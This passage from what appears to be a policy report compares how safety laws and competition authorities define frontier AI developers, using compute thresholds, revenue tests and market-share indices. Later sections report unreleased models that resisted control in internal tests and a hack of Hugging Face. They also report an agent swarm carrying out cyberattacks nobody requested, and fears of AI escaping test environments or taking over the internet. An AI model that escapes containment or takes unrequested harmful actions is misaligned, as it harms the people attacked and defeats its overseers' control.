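The $500 million can come from any business, so a carmaker that trained a frontier model would qualify on its car sales. It also includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. The CMA counted Microsoft's and OpenAI's chatbots together because Microsoft had "material influence" over OpenAI, but in California, influence without control would probably not be enough to add an investor's revenue to a developer's. This difference doesn't affect OpenAI, which earns far more than $500 million by itself, but it could matter to a start-up with a large minority investor.

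New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill set broad duties "without adequate specificity". The state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules and enforce them.

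New York's original RAISE Act covered models that had used more than $10^{26}$ operations and more than $100 million of compute, while the final version uses California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The legislature also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue, as described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The revenue threshold is again $500 million. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars and spent them on training could have been a large developer under the original act, but under the amended act it would not be one until its revenue passed that threshold.

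### South Korea and the US federal government

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that fills in its details took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Korean science ministry set the threshold for "high-performance AI" at $10^{26}$ operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Operators of such systems may have to carry out a plan for managing risks and protecting users over the system's whole life. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* mistakenly gives the threshold in operations per second, a measure of computer speed, when the ministry's figure is the cumulative number of operations used in training.

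The Korean law has a separate category for "high-impact" AI, based on what people use a system for. One system can belong to both categories and have two sets of duties. Enforcement has started leniently because the ministry promised to suspend fines for a time (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

The US federal government has moved in the other direction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export rules that used $10^{26}$ operations to identify which models to control, and the Trump administration withdrew them that May. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order can't repeal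 a state law by itself. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls SB 53 the first enforceable US framework for the most advanced systems and describes the federal debate as stalled.

### The rules applied to the two models

Suppose a developer offers each of the two models in all four places after New York's law takes effect.

| Rule | 405 billion parameters ($3.6 \times 10^{25}$) | 1 trillion parameters ($1.2 \times 10^{26}$) |
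|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | Not a frontier model | Frontier model; extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Not a frontier model | Frontier model; extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| South Korea | Below the threshold | High-performance AI |

Revenue changes the result only for the trillion-parameter model, and only in the two American states. Its developer would be a frontier developer there with $400 million in revenue and a large frontier developer with $600 million. The 405-billion-parameter model fails the compute test, which comes before the revenue test. Meta's revenue is many times the $500 million threshold, but a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would not by itself bring Meta under either state's law.

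The state laws use the previous year's revenue, so they can be slow to cover a fast-growing company. A developer whose sales rose from $400 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would not count as a large frontier developer until 2028.

### Capability thresholds in developers' own frameworks

None of these laws defines a frontier developer by its models' scores on weapons or hacking tests. Developers set most thresholds of that kind themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of ability, "High" and "Critical", for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model at the "High" level, and during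 development as well for a model at the "Critical" level. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published similar frameworks.

Developers often test whether a model has reached such a level with an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. Anthropic described one in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only ordinary internet resources scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The groups were small. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had reached its threshold, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards.

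Drawing up a list of companies this way would be hard, however. The result comes after the expensive part of training. It also depends on how hard the testers try, since better prompts or extra software tools can reveal abilities that a first test missed. And each company chooses its own levels, so two developers could rate the same model differently.

The California and New York laws use compute and revenue to determine which companies must set capability thresholds. Both states require large developers to publish frameworks that explain their approach to thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. California's definition of that risk specifies which harms a developer should consider, but not how capable a model must be before extra safeguards apply.

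### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that frontier AI rules should apply to companies based on their characteristics, rather than on whether they trained a particular model. They suggested annual spending on AI research and development as one trigger.

They argue that a model is awkward to regulate. A developer may put most of its compute into one long training run this year and into reinforcement learning or longer answers the next. A threshold written for the first approach can miss the second, but the company's total spending would show in both years that it was working at the frontier. They also argue that some risks depend on the company as a whole, including how well it protects its research secrets and how it uses unreleased models to build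 new ones. Tests of a single product won't reveal these risks.

The heaviest duties in California's law depend on a company's size, but they apply only if the company has started training a model above $10^{26}$ operations. A developer that spread an enormous budget over many models of $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations each would never reach that threshold, but a spending trigger would cover it. Spending is also a better measure than revenue for a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. The company had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product.

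A spending trigger or a revenue test would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. This risk is lower if dangerous abilities appear first at companies with enormous budgets. The first model to reach a given ability will probably come from such a company, but imitators a year or two later are less likely to. A spending rule also needs a careful definition of AI research. Otherwise, it could cover a social media company that spends heavily on ranking posts and has no interest in building frontier models.

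### What a compute threshold misses

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better algorithms had halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a developer could match the 405-billion-parameter model 16 months later with a quarter of the compute, or about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The new model would fall just below the EU threshold despite being as capable as one well above it. The Commission could still designate it, but only after someone noticed it.

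A more practical problem is that the laws count compute used after pretraining, the first long training run on general text, but outsiders usually estimate a model's total from only its parameters and pretraining text. xAI indicated in July 2025 that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. If a developer did the same with a model that took $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations to pretrain, the total would be $1.2 \times 10^{26}$, and the usual estimate would wrongly place the model below the American and Korean thresholds.

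The compute a model uses to answer a question doesn't count as training compute. A dense model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer from the 405-billion-parameter model takes about $8 \times 10^{14}$ operations. If the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 100 times as many. OpenAI showed with its o1 model in 2024 that this extra reasoning can greatly improve results on hard problems in mathematics and programming. Two customers may therefore get quite different abilities from one model, although its training compute is the same for both.

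Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, creates a wider gap. Suppose the trillion-parameter model writes 1 trillion tokens of private training text, using $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations. A developer then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on that text and 9 trillion other tokens, which takes another $1.8 \times 10^{24}$. The smaller model's total under the EU guidelines is $3.8 \times 10^{24}$, well below the threshold. The $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations used to train the larger model don't count, although they contributed to the smaller model's ability. New York's original act addressed this by covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train.

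Specialised models can fall outside these rules for another reason. California and the EU both regulate models with general abilities, so a program that only designs proteins may not be covered, regardless of compute. Such a program could still create some of the biological risks these laws are meant to address.

These gaps matter less at the very front of the field, where developers use so much compute that they will cross $10^{26}$ even with excellent algorithms. The threshold therefore still captures the companies most likely to produce a new dangerous ability, but it is much less reliable for capturing those that later copy it. The EU's power to designate a model is the main legal answer to the problem of later copying, but it depends on officials watching models that nobody had to report.

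### How many models cross the thresholds

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models will have passed $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ operations by the end of each year to 2028. They first projected the world's supply of AI compute, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed developers would use 40 percent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. Then they divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions.

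| By the end of | Models above $10^{25}$ FLOP: median (90% range) | Models above $10^{26}$ FLOP: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The method did reasonably well on recent data, giving 23 models above $10^{25}$ at the end of 2024, when Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had found 24. By April 2025, Epoch's count of publicly available models was about 30 above $10^{25}$ and 2 above $10^{26}$. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported a year later that journalists still expected "tens of models" to pass the EU threshold within months. That expectation fits the direction of the forecast but can't confirm its numbers.

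The forecast is not a count of models under EU law, because it includes some models that will never be on sale in Europe and others that were on the market before the duties began. It also omits some models, because Epoch's database includes only notable ones, and it leaves out companies that become providers by modifying a model.

The forecast counts models rather than developers, and one company can release several large models a year. It does include an assumption about how many companies can work at the largest scale. Kumar and Manning assume that the largest training run uses roughly 5 to 50 percent of the year's compute for released models. At 50 percent, at most two developers could carry out a run that size, and at 5 percent, up to 20 could. The middle of the range is about 16 percent, which allows six such runs. They based the range on past data and a belief that more companies would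 join, so six is an input to the forecast, not a finding.

The number of models above the threshold is much steadier if the threshold moves with the largest model. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. A regulator with a small staff might like that stability. A moving threshold makes sense if a model is risky because it can do something that no earlier model could. But a model that is risky because it can help make a weapon stays just as risky after someone trains a bigger one.

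## Which developers each definition includes, and how concentrated they are

A developer can sell AI models, train very large ones, do both or do neither. The table sorts some organisations by whether they sell models (or products built on them) and whether they have probably trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in the American state laws and in South Korea. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so several placements are estimates.

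| | Probably above $10^{26}$ operations | Probably below $10^{26}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial sales | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | Perplexity, Together AI, Fireworks, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI |
| Few or no sales of models | Meta | The Swiss consortium behind Apertus, Te Hiku Media |

A competition authority and a safety regulator would both look at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but they would weigh them differently. xAI's Grok had 2.8 percent of visits to AI chatbot websites in May 2026, so xAI would be a minor seller in most competition cases. But its training runs are among the largest in the industry, and Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that training Grok 3 took more than $10^{26}$ operations.

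Perplexity has millions of users, but its chatbot relies mostly on other developers' models, which it has adapted or rents. Together AI and Fireworks host open-weight models and sell access to them. All three companies have customers, but none has carried out a large training run. Microsoft is harder to place because it trains its own models but runs Copilot largely on OpenAI's.

DeepSeek trains its own models, but economically. According to its technical report, DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which comes to

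$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

DeepSeek V3's training compute was a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek's later models are probably larger, but V3 was enough to make the company a well-known competitor of OpenAI.

Moonshot AI may have a model with presumed systemic risk in the EU without being a frontier developer in California. Its open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 used about 3.2 percent of its parameters for each token. If K3 uses the same fraction, or about 90 billion parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, training took about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is above the EU threshold but below California's threshold of $10^{26}$. To reach California's threshold at that fraction,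 Moonshot would need about 186 trillion tokens, or a great deal of reinforcement learning afterwards. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, may also fall between the two thresholds.

Meta is the clearest case of a developer at the frontier with hardly any model sales. In October 2026 the industry analyst Patience (2026) described Muse Wonder as Meta's first model to match those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three days after releasing it, Meta gave away an 816-billion-parameter open-weight model, Muse Spark Open. Patience points out that Meta makes no money directly from either model and has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell them. If training Muse Wonder took more than $10^{26}$ operations, as it probably did for a model at that level, Meta's advertising revenue makes it a *large* frontier developer under California's law.

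Meta would have a larger market share if competition officials counted use instead of sales. Google estimated in March 2025 that Meta AI received more queries than any chatbot except ChatGPT, mostly because Meta had put it into apps that people already used. Safe Superintelligence had released no product by April 2025, so it had no sales or users. It would join Meta in the table if its training runs have been large enough.

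The last group gets little attention from either kind of regulator. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Mozilla also mentions Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for a language with almost no commercial market.

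### Models that nobody outside the company can buy

The table groups companies, but a company's strongest model may belong in a different group from the company itself. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have large sales, but both have unreleased models with no sales.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article from November 2026, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reports that the unreleased models are far more powerful than anything the companies sell, and that researchers have found them difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some think the problem has a technical solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

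Internal models don't show up in market shares, but they can still do harm. A thief could copy one, or a model could escape a test environment and break into other computers. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face.

Anonymous accounts are weaker evidence than published test results, and the sources may include people who are unusually worried. But some of what they describe is visible from outside. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years. So there is a real gap between the models Anthropic sells and the models it has, whether or not the employees' fears are justified.

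That gap could grow. Staff at both companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only, and OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Market shares would then be based on products increasingly far behind the models a safety regulator cares about. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

A competition authority might eventually notice an internal model through its effect on the developer's sales. If the model writes software for its developer or produces training data, the developer's next product may be better or cheaper and win customers. But those sales come months after the model was built, and the authority could infer little from them about the model's capabilities.

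### Why the two lists differ

Most buyers don't need the most capable model. Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026 the four highest-scoring models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open-weight. Closed models could handle tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours, and open ones reached the same level a little over four months later. Either kind could handle shorter tasks, so a buyer whose tasks take two hours may treat the two as substitutes, which is a reason to put them in one relevant market. A safety regulator is more interested in the hardest tasks, where they differ. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI and may prefer to find a small gap, but Epoch AI also estimates the lag at about four months.

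Price matters to the same buyers. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), a Chinese technology report, describes two models that OpenAI launched in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out on 4 September. GPT-6.1 Sol followed on 30 September and matched Astra on a test of complex software engineering, at about a fifth of the cost per task. Sol could be the most important launch of the year for a software company, but the more important date for a safety regulator is 4 September, or whenever OpenAI first had a model that capable. Low prices affect safety if they let many more people misuse a model, but they don't make the model more capable.

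The two definitions can also include a company at different times, because safety duties can begin long before sales do. A new laboratory could be a frontier developer for a year before it had a customer. A company can also keep selling its old models, or hosting other developers' models, after it stops training large ones.

A single request can involve several companies, so the lists also depend on what officials treat as one unit. When a business sends a request to a DeepSeek model hosted by Together AI, Together AI sells the product and collects the revenue, but the tokens count toward DeepSeek's total if usage is measured by developer, because DeepSeek trained the model. A safety rule would likewise apply to DeepSeek, but only if the model was large enough. If the business buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon deals with the customer and also owns part of Anthropic, which trained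 the model.

Counting linked companies as one supplier can change concentration figures substantially. In May 2026 ChatGPT had 52.7 percent of visits to AI chatbot websites and Microsoft's Copilot had 2.0 percent. Treating OpenAI and Microsoft as one supplier, as the CMA did in 2024, raises the HHI by $2 \times 52.7 \times 2.0$, or 211 points, more than twice the 100-point threshold in the US merger guidelines. Combining Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude would add 486 points, although the CMA found in 2024 that Google's stake gave it no material influence over Anthropic. Under a safety rule that applies to whoever trained the model, the four companies would still be separate developers.

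Antitrust and safety definitions also differ in geographic scope. The CMA treated chatbots and foundation models as worldwide markets, so a Chinese developer counts as a competitor wherever it has its offices. Safety laws have territorial limits. The EU's duties apply to a Chinese developer that places a large model on the European market, but not to one that uses its model only inside China. This difference matters because almost all leading models come from the United States or China, as the OECD notes. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 important open models, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in adoption in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead. Californians can download and run these models even if California has no practical way to regulate their developers.

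### The OECD's count of developers

The OECD found 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of models in use rose from 22 to 453 over that period, so the average per developer rose from about 2.4 to 9.6. Counting models would therefore overstate the growth in the number of developers.

The number of developers on what the OECD calls the AI Economic Frontier rose more slowly, from 2 to 8 over three years. The OECD combines common benchmarks into a quality score and compares it with each model's API price. A model is on the frontier if no other model offers equal or better quality for the same price or less. Six invented models show how this differs from a safety frontier, which in this example includes every model that scores 80 or more on a test of dangerous abilities. For simplicity, the same score measures quality and danger.

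| Model | Score | Price per million tokens | On the price-performance frontier? | On the safety frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | $50 | Yes | Yes |
| Q | 85 | $30 | Yes | Yes |
| R | 84 | $35 | No, because Q is better and cheaper | Yes |
| S | 60 | $4 | Yes | No |
| T | 30 | $0.20 | Yes | No |
| U | 95 | Not for sale | No | Yes |

Four models are on each frontier, but only P and Q are on both. R is nearly as dangerous as Q but is not on the economic frontier because it is poor value. If R's developer cut its price to $29, R would be on the economic frontier without any change to the model. U is the most capable of the six models but has no price, so the OECD's method could not include it.

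The two frontiers also change differently over time. The OECD reports that models typically stay on its frontier for only a few months before better or cheaper ones replace them, and it reasonably treats this turnover as a sign of competitive pressure. But a dangerous model stays on the safety frontier after buyers have switched to other models, and if its weights are public, the developer can't withdraw it.

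The rise from 2 to 8 is good evidence that more companies can offer an attractive product, but much weaker evidence about how many can build the most dangerous models. It doesn't measure how customers divide their spending among those 8.

### What a count leaves out

If 47 developers had equal shares, the HHI would be 213, which is very low. The table compares equal shares with a market where one developer has 60 percent and the others split the rest equally.

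| Number of developers | HHI with equal shares | HHI if one has 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 213 | 3,635 |
| 8 | 1,250 | 3,829 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 4,133 |

If one developer holds 60 percent of the market, increasing the number of developers from 4 to 47 lowers the index by only about 500, leaving it at twice the US threshold for high concentration. The OECD's figure of 47 developers is therefore compatible with a very concentrated market.

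### Shares of revenue, tokens, visits and compute

Actual shares are available for only some developers, and the sources measure different things at different times in 2026.

| | Revenue, July to September (two companies only) | Tokens on Vercel's gateway, summer | Worldwide website visits, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 37.1% | Not available | 52.7% |
| Anthropic | 62.9% | 24.5% | 8.9% |
| Google | Not available | Not available | 27.3% |
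| DeepSeek | Not available | 25.2% | 4.0% |
| xAI | Not available | Not available | 2.8% |
| HHI | 5,333 | 1,235 or more | 3,631 |

The revenue figures are the most relevant to a competition authority and the least complete. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus, which 孙 cites, gives $16.956 billion. These two figures produce a concentration index of 5,333, but the minimum for two companies is 5,000, so the score is not very informative by itself. Google, xAI and the Chinese developers also sell models, but separate figures for their model revenue are missing.

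The two known figures still put a limit on how competitive the whole market could be. Suppose all other developers together earned $R$ billion that quarter, and that they were so numerous and so small that their own shares added nothing to the index. Then

$$\text{HHI} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{16.956^2 + 10^2}{(26.956 + R)^2}.$$

The result falls below 1,800 only if $R$ is more than about $19.4 billion. If Google earned much of that revenue, the others would have to earn even more. So a market containing all of these sales was highly concentrated unless OpenAI and Anthropic together had less than about 58 percent of the world's model revenue.

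Anthropic and OpenAI calculate revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales that its cloud partners make, while OpenAI counts only its own portion in some of these channels, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026) explains. If, hypothetically, $4 billion of Anthropic's total belonged to its partners, its share of the two companies' revenue would fall from 63 to 56 percent. The HHI would hardly change, at about 5,080.

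A more serious problem is that these totals mix several possible relevant markets. OpenAI gets about half its revenue from businesses and half from consumers. Anthropic gets about 45 percent of its revenue from its API and the rest from products such as subscriptions (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*). OpenAI would have a much larger share of a consumer chatbot market than it has in the table. Revenue also gives little weight to free users, who make up more than nine-tenths of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. They add to revenue only through advertising, which had reached about $1 billion a year by the end of August.

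The token shares come from Vercel, a cloud company whose AI Gateway passes software developers' requests to many models. *Open Weights vs Closed Weights*, an article by the software company MindStudio, gives shares for only two developers, DeepSeek and Anthropic. The squares of those shares add up to 1,235 points. If no other developer was larger than DeepSeek, the full index would be between 1,235 and 2,500, a range that includes the US threshold. Akimitsu's score of about 1,150 for OpenRouter in July 2026 suggests the lower end is more likely.

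Shares on a gateway can change greatly within two months. Open-weight models handled 28.4 percent of Vercel's tokens on 24 June and a record 62 percent on 22 August (Constellation Research, *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*). They averaged 56 percent in August, while the average price per token fell by 23.2 percent (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). On OpenRouter, they accounted for 69.1 percent of the volume with a named model in one week of mid-2026 (Tunguz, 2026, *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*). An authority that used June's figures for a decision in September would have misidentified the leading group.

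Constellation Research warns against treating Vercel's figures as overall market shares. Gateways attract programmers who want to compare models and save money, while large companies often have contracts directly with a model developer or a cloud company. AIMultiple adds that OpenRouter's statistics leave out customers who connect an existing account with a developer, since the developer bills them directly. Gateway data therefore probably overstates the share of open-weight models and makes the market look less concentrated than it is. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls all measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise". The big cloud companies could improve them considerably, but Lambert has not seen any of them publish use by type of model.

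Website visits give the most complete set of shares. PPC Land (2026) published Similarweb's estimates for seven chatbots, including Copilot at 2.0 percent and Perplexity at 1.3 percent, and only 1 percent of visits went to others. A year earlier, when ChatGPT had 76.4 percent, the same seven had a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of about 5,960. The index fell by more than 2,300 points over the year, but a count of the chatbots listed would not show this because the number stayed at seven.

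Like the UK figures from 2024, these estimates leave out mobile apps and chatbots built into other software. They also leave out business use through an API. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that visits to ChatGPT stayed roughly flat while visits to all generative AI sites grew by 70 percent, so the fall in ChatGPT's share is not direct evidence that people switched.

Compute would be the best measure for comparison with safety rules, but it has the worst data. Estimates exist for individual models, but there is no reliable set of figures for each developer's share of the world's training compute in 2026. Kumar and Manning put the largest training run at 5 to 50 percent of a year's compute for released models. Squaring that share gives 25 to 2,500 points, a range too wide to be useful.

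The OECD does give market shares for companies that supply computing. Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors in 2023, which alone means an HHI of at least 8,100. The three largest cloud providers had 74 percent of their market that year, which means an HHI of at least 1,825. These figures measure concentration among developers' suppliers, so they don't show how many laboratories used the chips for training.

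### Why these measures can't simply be combined

Thomas explains why officials can't average the columns to get one share for each developer. He examines turnover, token volume, downloads and web traffic, and concludes that data covering the whole market in comparable units is hard to get because developers supply models in so many ways.

The difference in units is harder to fix. DeepSeek had 25.2 percent of tokens on Vercel and 4.0 percent of website visits. The average, 14.6 percent, isn't a share of any product that customers buy. The two figures also cover different customers in different months, so a larger sample wouldn't make them comparable.

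Even on the same platform, shares of tokens and shares of revenue can be very different. On Vercel, DeepSeek and Anthropic had almost equal numbers of tokens, with Anthropic at 49 percent of their combined total. If DeepSeek's tokens cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's, Anthropic would have 91 percent of their combined revenue. MindStudio reports a similar contrast across the industry, with OpenAI and Anthropic still receiving most of the money customers spend on running models. An official worried about who can raise prices would probably prefer to measure revenue, while one worried about how many systems would fail if a model had a serious flaw might prefer tokens.

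Downloads differ even more from the other measures. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) calculated the HHI and other measures of concentration from Hugging Face downloads of 851,000 models, and found a steep decline in the share of large American companies. Downloads are useful for studying open-weight models, but someone may download a model and never run it, or download it once and serve a million customers. Closed models have no downloads, so Anthropic's market share by this measure would be zero.

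Thomas calls for more research, particularly surveys. Researchers can use surveys to ask customers what they would switch to. The answers are hypothetical, but they are comparable between a chatbot subscriber and a company running its own copy of DeepSeek.

In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (2026), Reiko Aoki of the Japan Fair Trade Commission suggests keeping the measures separate in a dashboard that covers market power, entry and growth, innovation, changes in the ranking of firms, switching, and access to important inputs. This avoids adding tokens to visits. However, the weight of each item would vary between technologies and over time, so two authorities could disagree about whether a market was competitive even if they used the same dashboard.

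### From expected monopoly to fierce competition

Economists' expectations about concentration have changed along with the data. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company could supply everyone more cheaply than several. Training a model is expensive, but each extra answer costs little. Suppose training costs $1 billion, each unit of use costs $4 to supply, and customers want 1 billion units. One developer can supply them at an average cost of $5 per unit. If two developers each train a model and supply half the units, the average rises to $6.

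A year later, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, the same economists described fierce competition among the leading developers. They still expected economies of scale to push the industry towards concentration, and they worried that the market might tip towards one company or that large technology companies might exploit their control of cloud computing and other inputs. They had mainly changed their view of the current market. Investors had been willing to pay for several expensive models at once, which a simple cost comparison doesn't rule out.

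Events since 2024 support their description of competition more than they support the original forecast. OpenAI still led Anthropic in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, with about $5.7 billion to Anthropic's roughly $4.8 billion, based on working back from the growth rates the two companies reported. By the second quarter, Anthropic led by about $11.6 billion to $6.7 billion. The HHI for the two companies barely moved while the leader changed, going from about 5,040 in the first quarter to 5,333 in the third.

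The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp thinks such reversals are likely to continue. In *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products* (2026), he argues that shares in digital markets can shift abruptly because many products are free, switching is easy and people use several at once. He cites the rise of Grok and DeepSeek as evidence that dominant positions are vulnerable. Similarweb's figures only partly support these examples. Grok had 2.8 percent of visits in both June 2025 and May 2026, and DeepSeek's share fell from 5.3 to 4.0 percent. Gemini gained 18.4 percentage points in that period, more than three-quarters of what ChatGPT lost. The chatbot market became less concentrated, but mostly because Google, one of the world's largest companies, promoted Gemini. DeepSeek's rise on Vercel, where it passed Anthropic, is better evidence for his argument.

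Costs could still favour a few developers later. The OECD expects the risks from concentration in chips, cloud services and skilled workers to increase, and it lists self-improving models as a possible advantage for the leading developers. If the strongest internal models speed up their developers' research, as some people at those companies expect, the leaders might widen their lead in capability before their market shares changed.

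*Who Wins AI?*, a December 2026 policy paper by Gahntz, describes four possible futures for the structure of the market, depending on whether models become interchangeable and whether building them still requires enormous amounts of capital. If capital needs fall and models become interchangeable, both regulators would have long lists of developers. If capital needs stay high and models remain distinct, both lists would be short.

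In the other two futures, the two lists of developers could differ. In one, models are as interchangeable as crude oil, but only huge companies can afford to produce them. Customers could switch easily and prices might stay low, while the safety regulator would have only a few developers to watch. In the other, cheap specialised models lead in different fields. A competition authority might then find several narrow markets, each with a dominant seller, but few of those sellers might cross a compute threshold.

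## How the two definitions lead to opposite conclusions

In September 2026 the heads of the largest US developers publicly backed slower AI progress. A safety regulator would want a slowdown to include every company that could build the most dangerous models, since any company left out could still build them. A competition authority would worry about an agreement that wide, because customers who wanted better models sooner would have no other supplier.

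### The slowdown dispute

The dispute began on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had started helping to build the next generation of AI, and this could outrun developers' ability to control it. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the whole internet.

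Amodei proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not its rivals followed. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", though Amodei did not want to halt training. Governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries.

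The antitrust problem comes from the agreement among companies. Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". He suggested that the US government could "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" without taking part in them, according to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026). *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) points out that he proposed the waiver only in a footnote. In the main text, Amodei wanted every US frontier lab to be regulated, so that no company would lose business by slowing down. He preferred capability "checkpoints" to limits on training compute, which he thought companies could get around more easily. For example, a model that could break out of common test environments would need certified safety properties before release.

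Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Parekh adds that Microsoft agreed and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had taken the opposite view two days earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. On 14 September Altman added that OpenAI could begin this work without waiting for new laws or an antitrust exemption. A day later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that its work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier.

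On 15 September, US Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and said that President Trump would set the government's AI policy. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes him as doubting the companies' sincerity.

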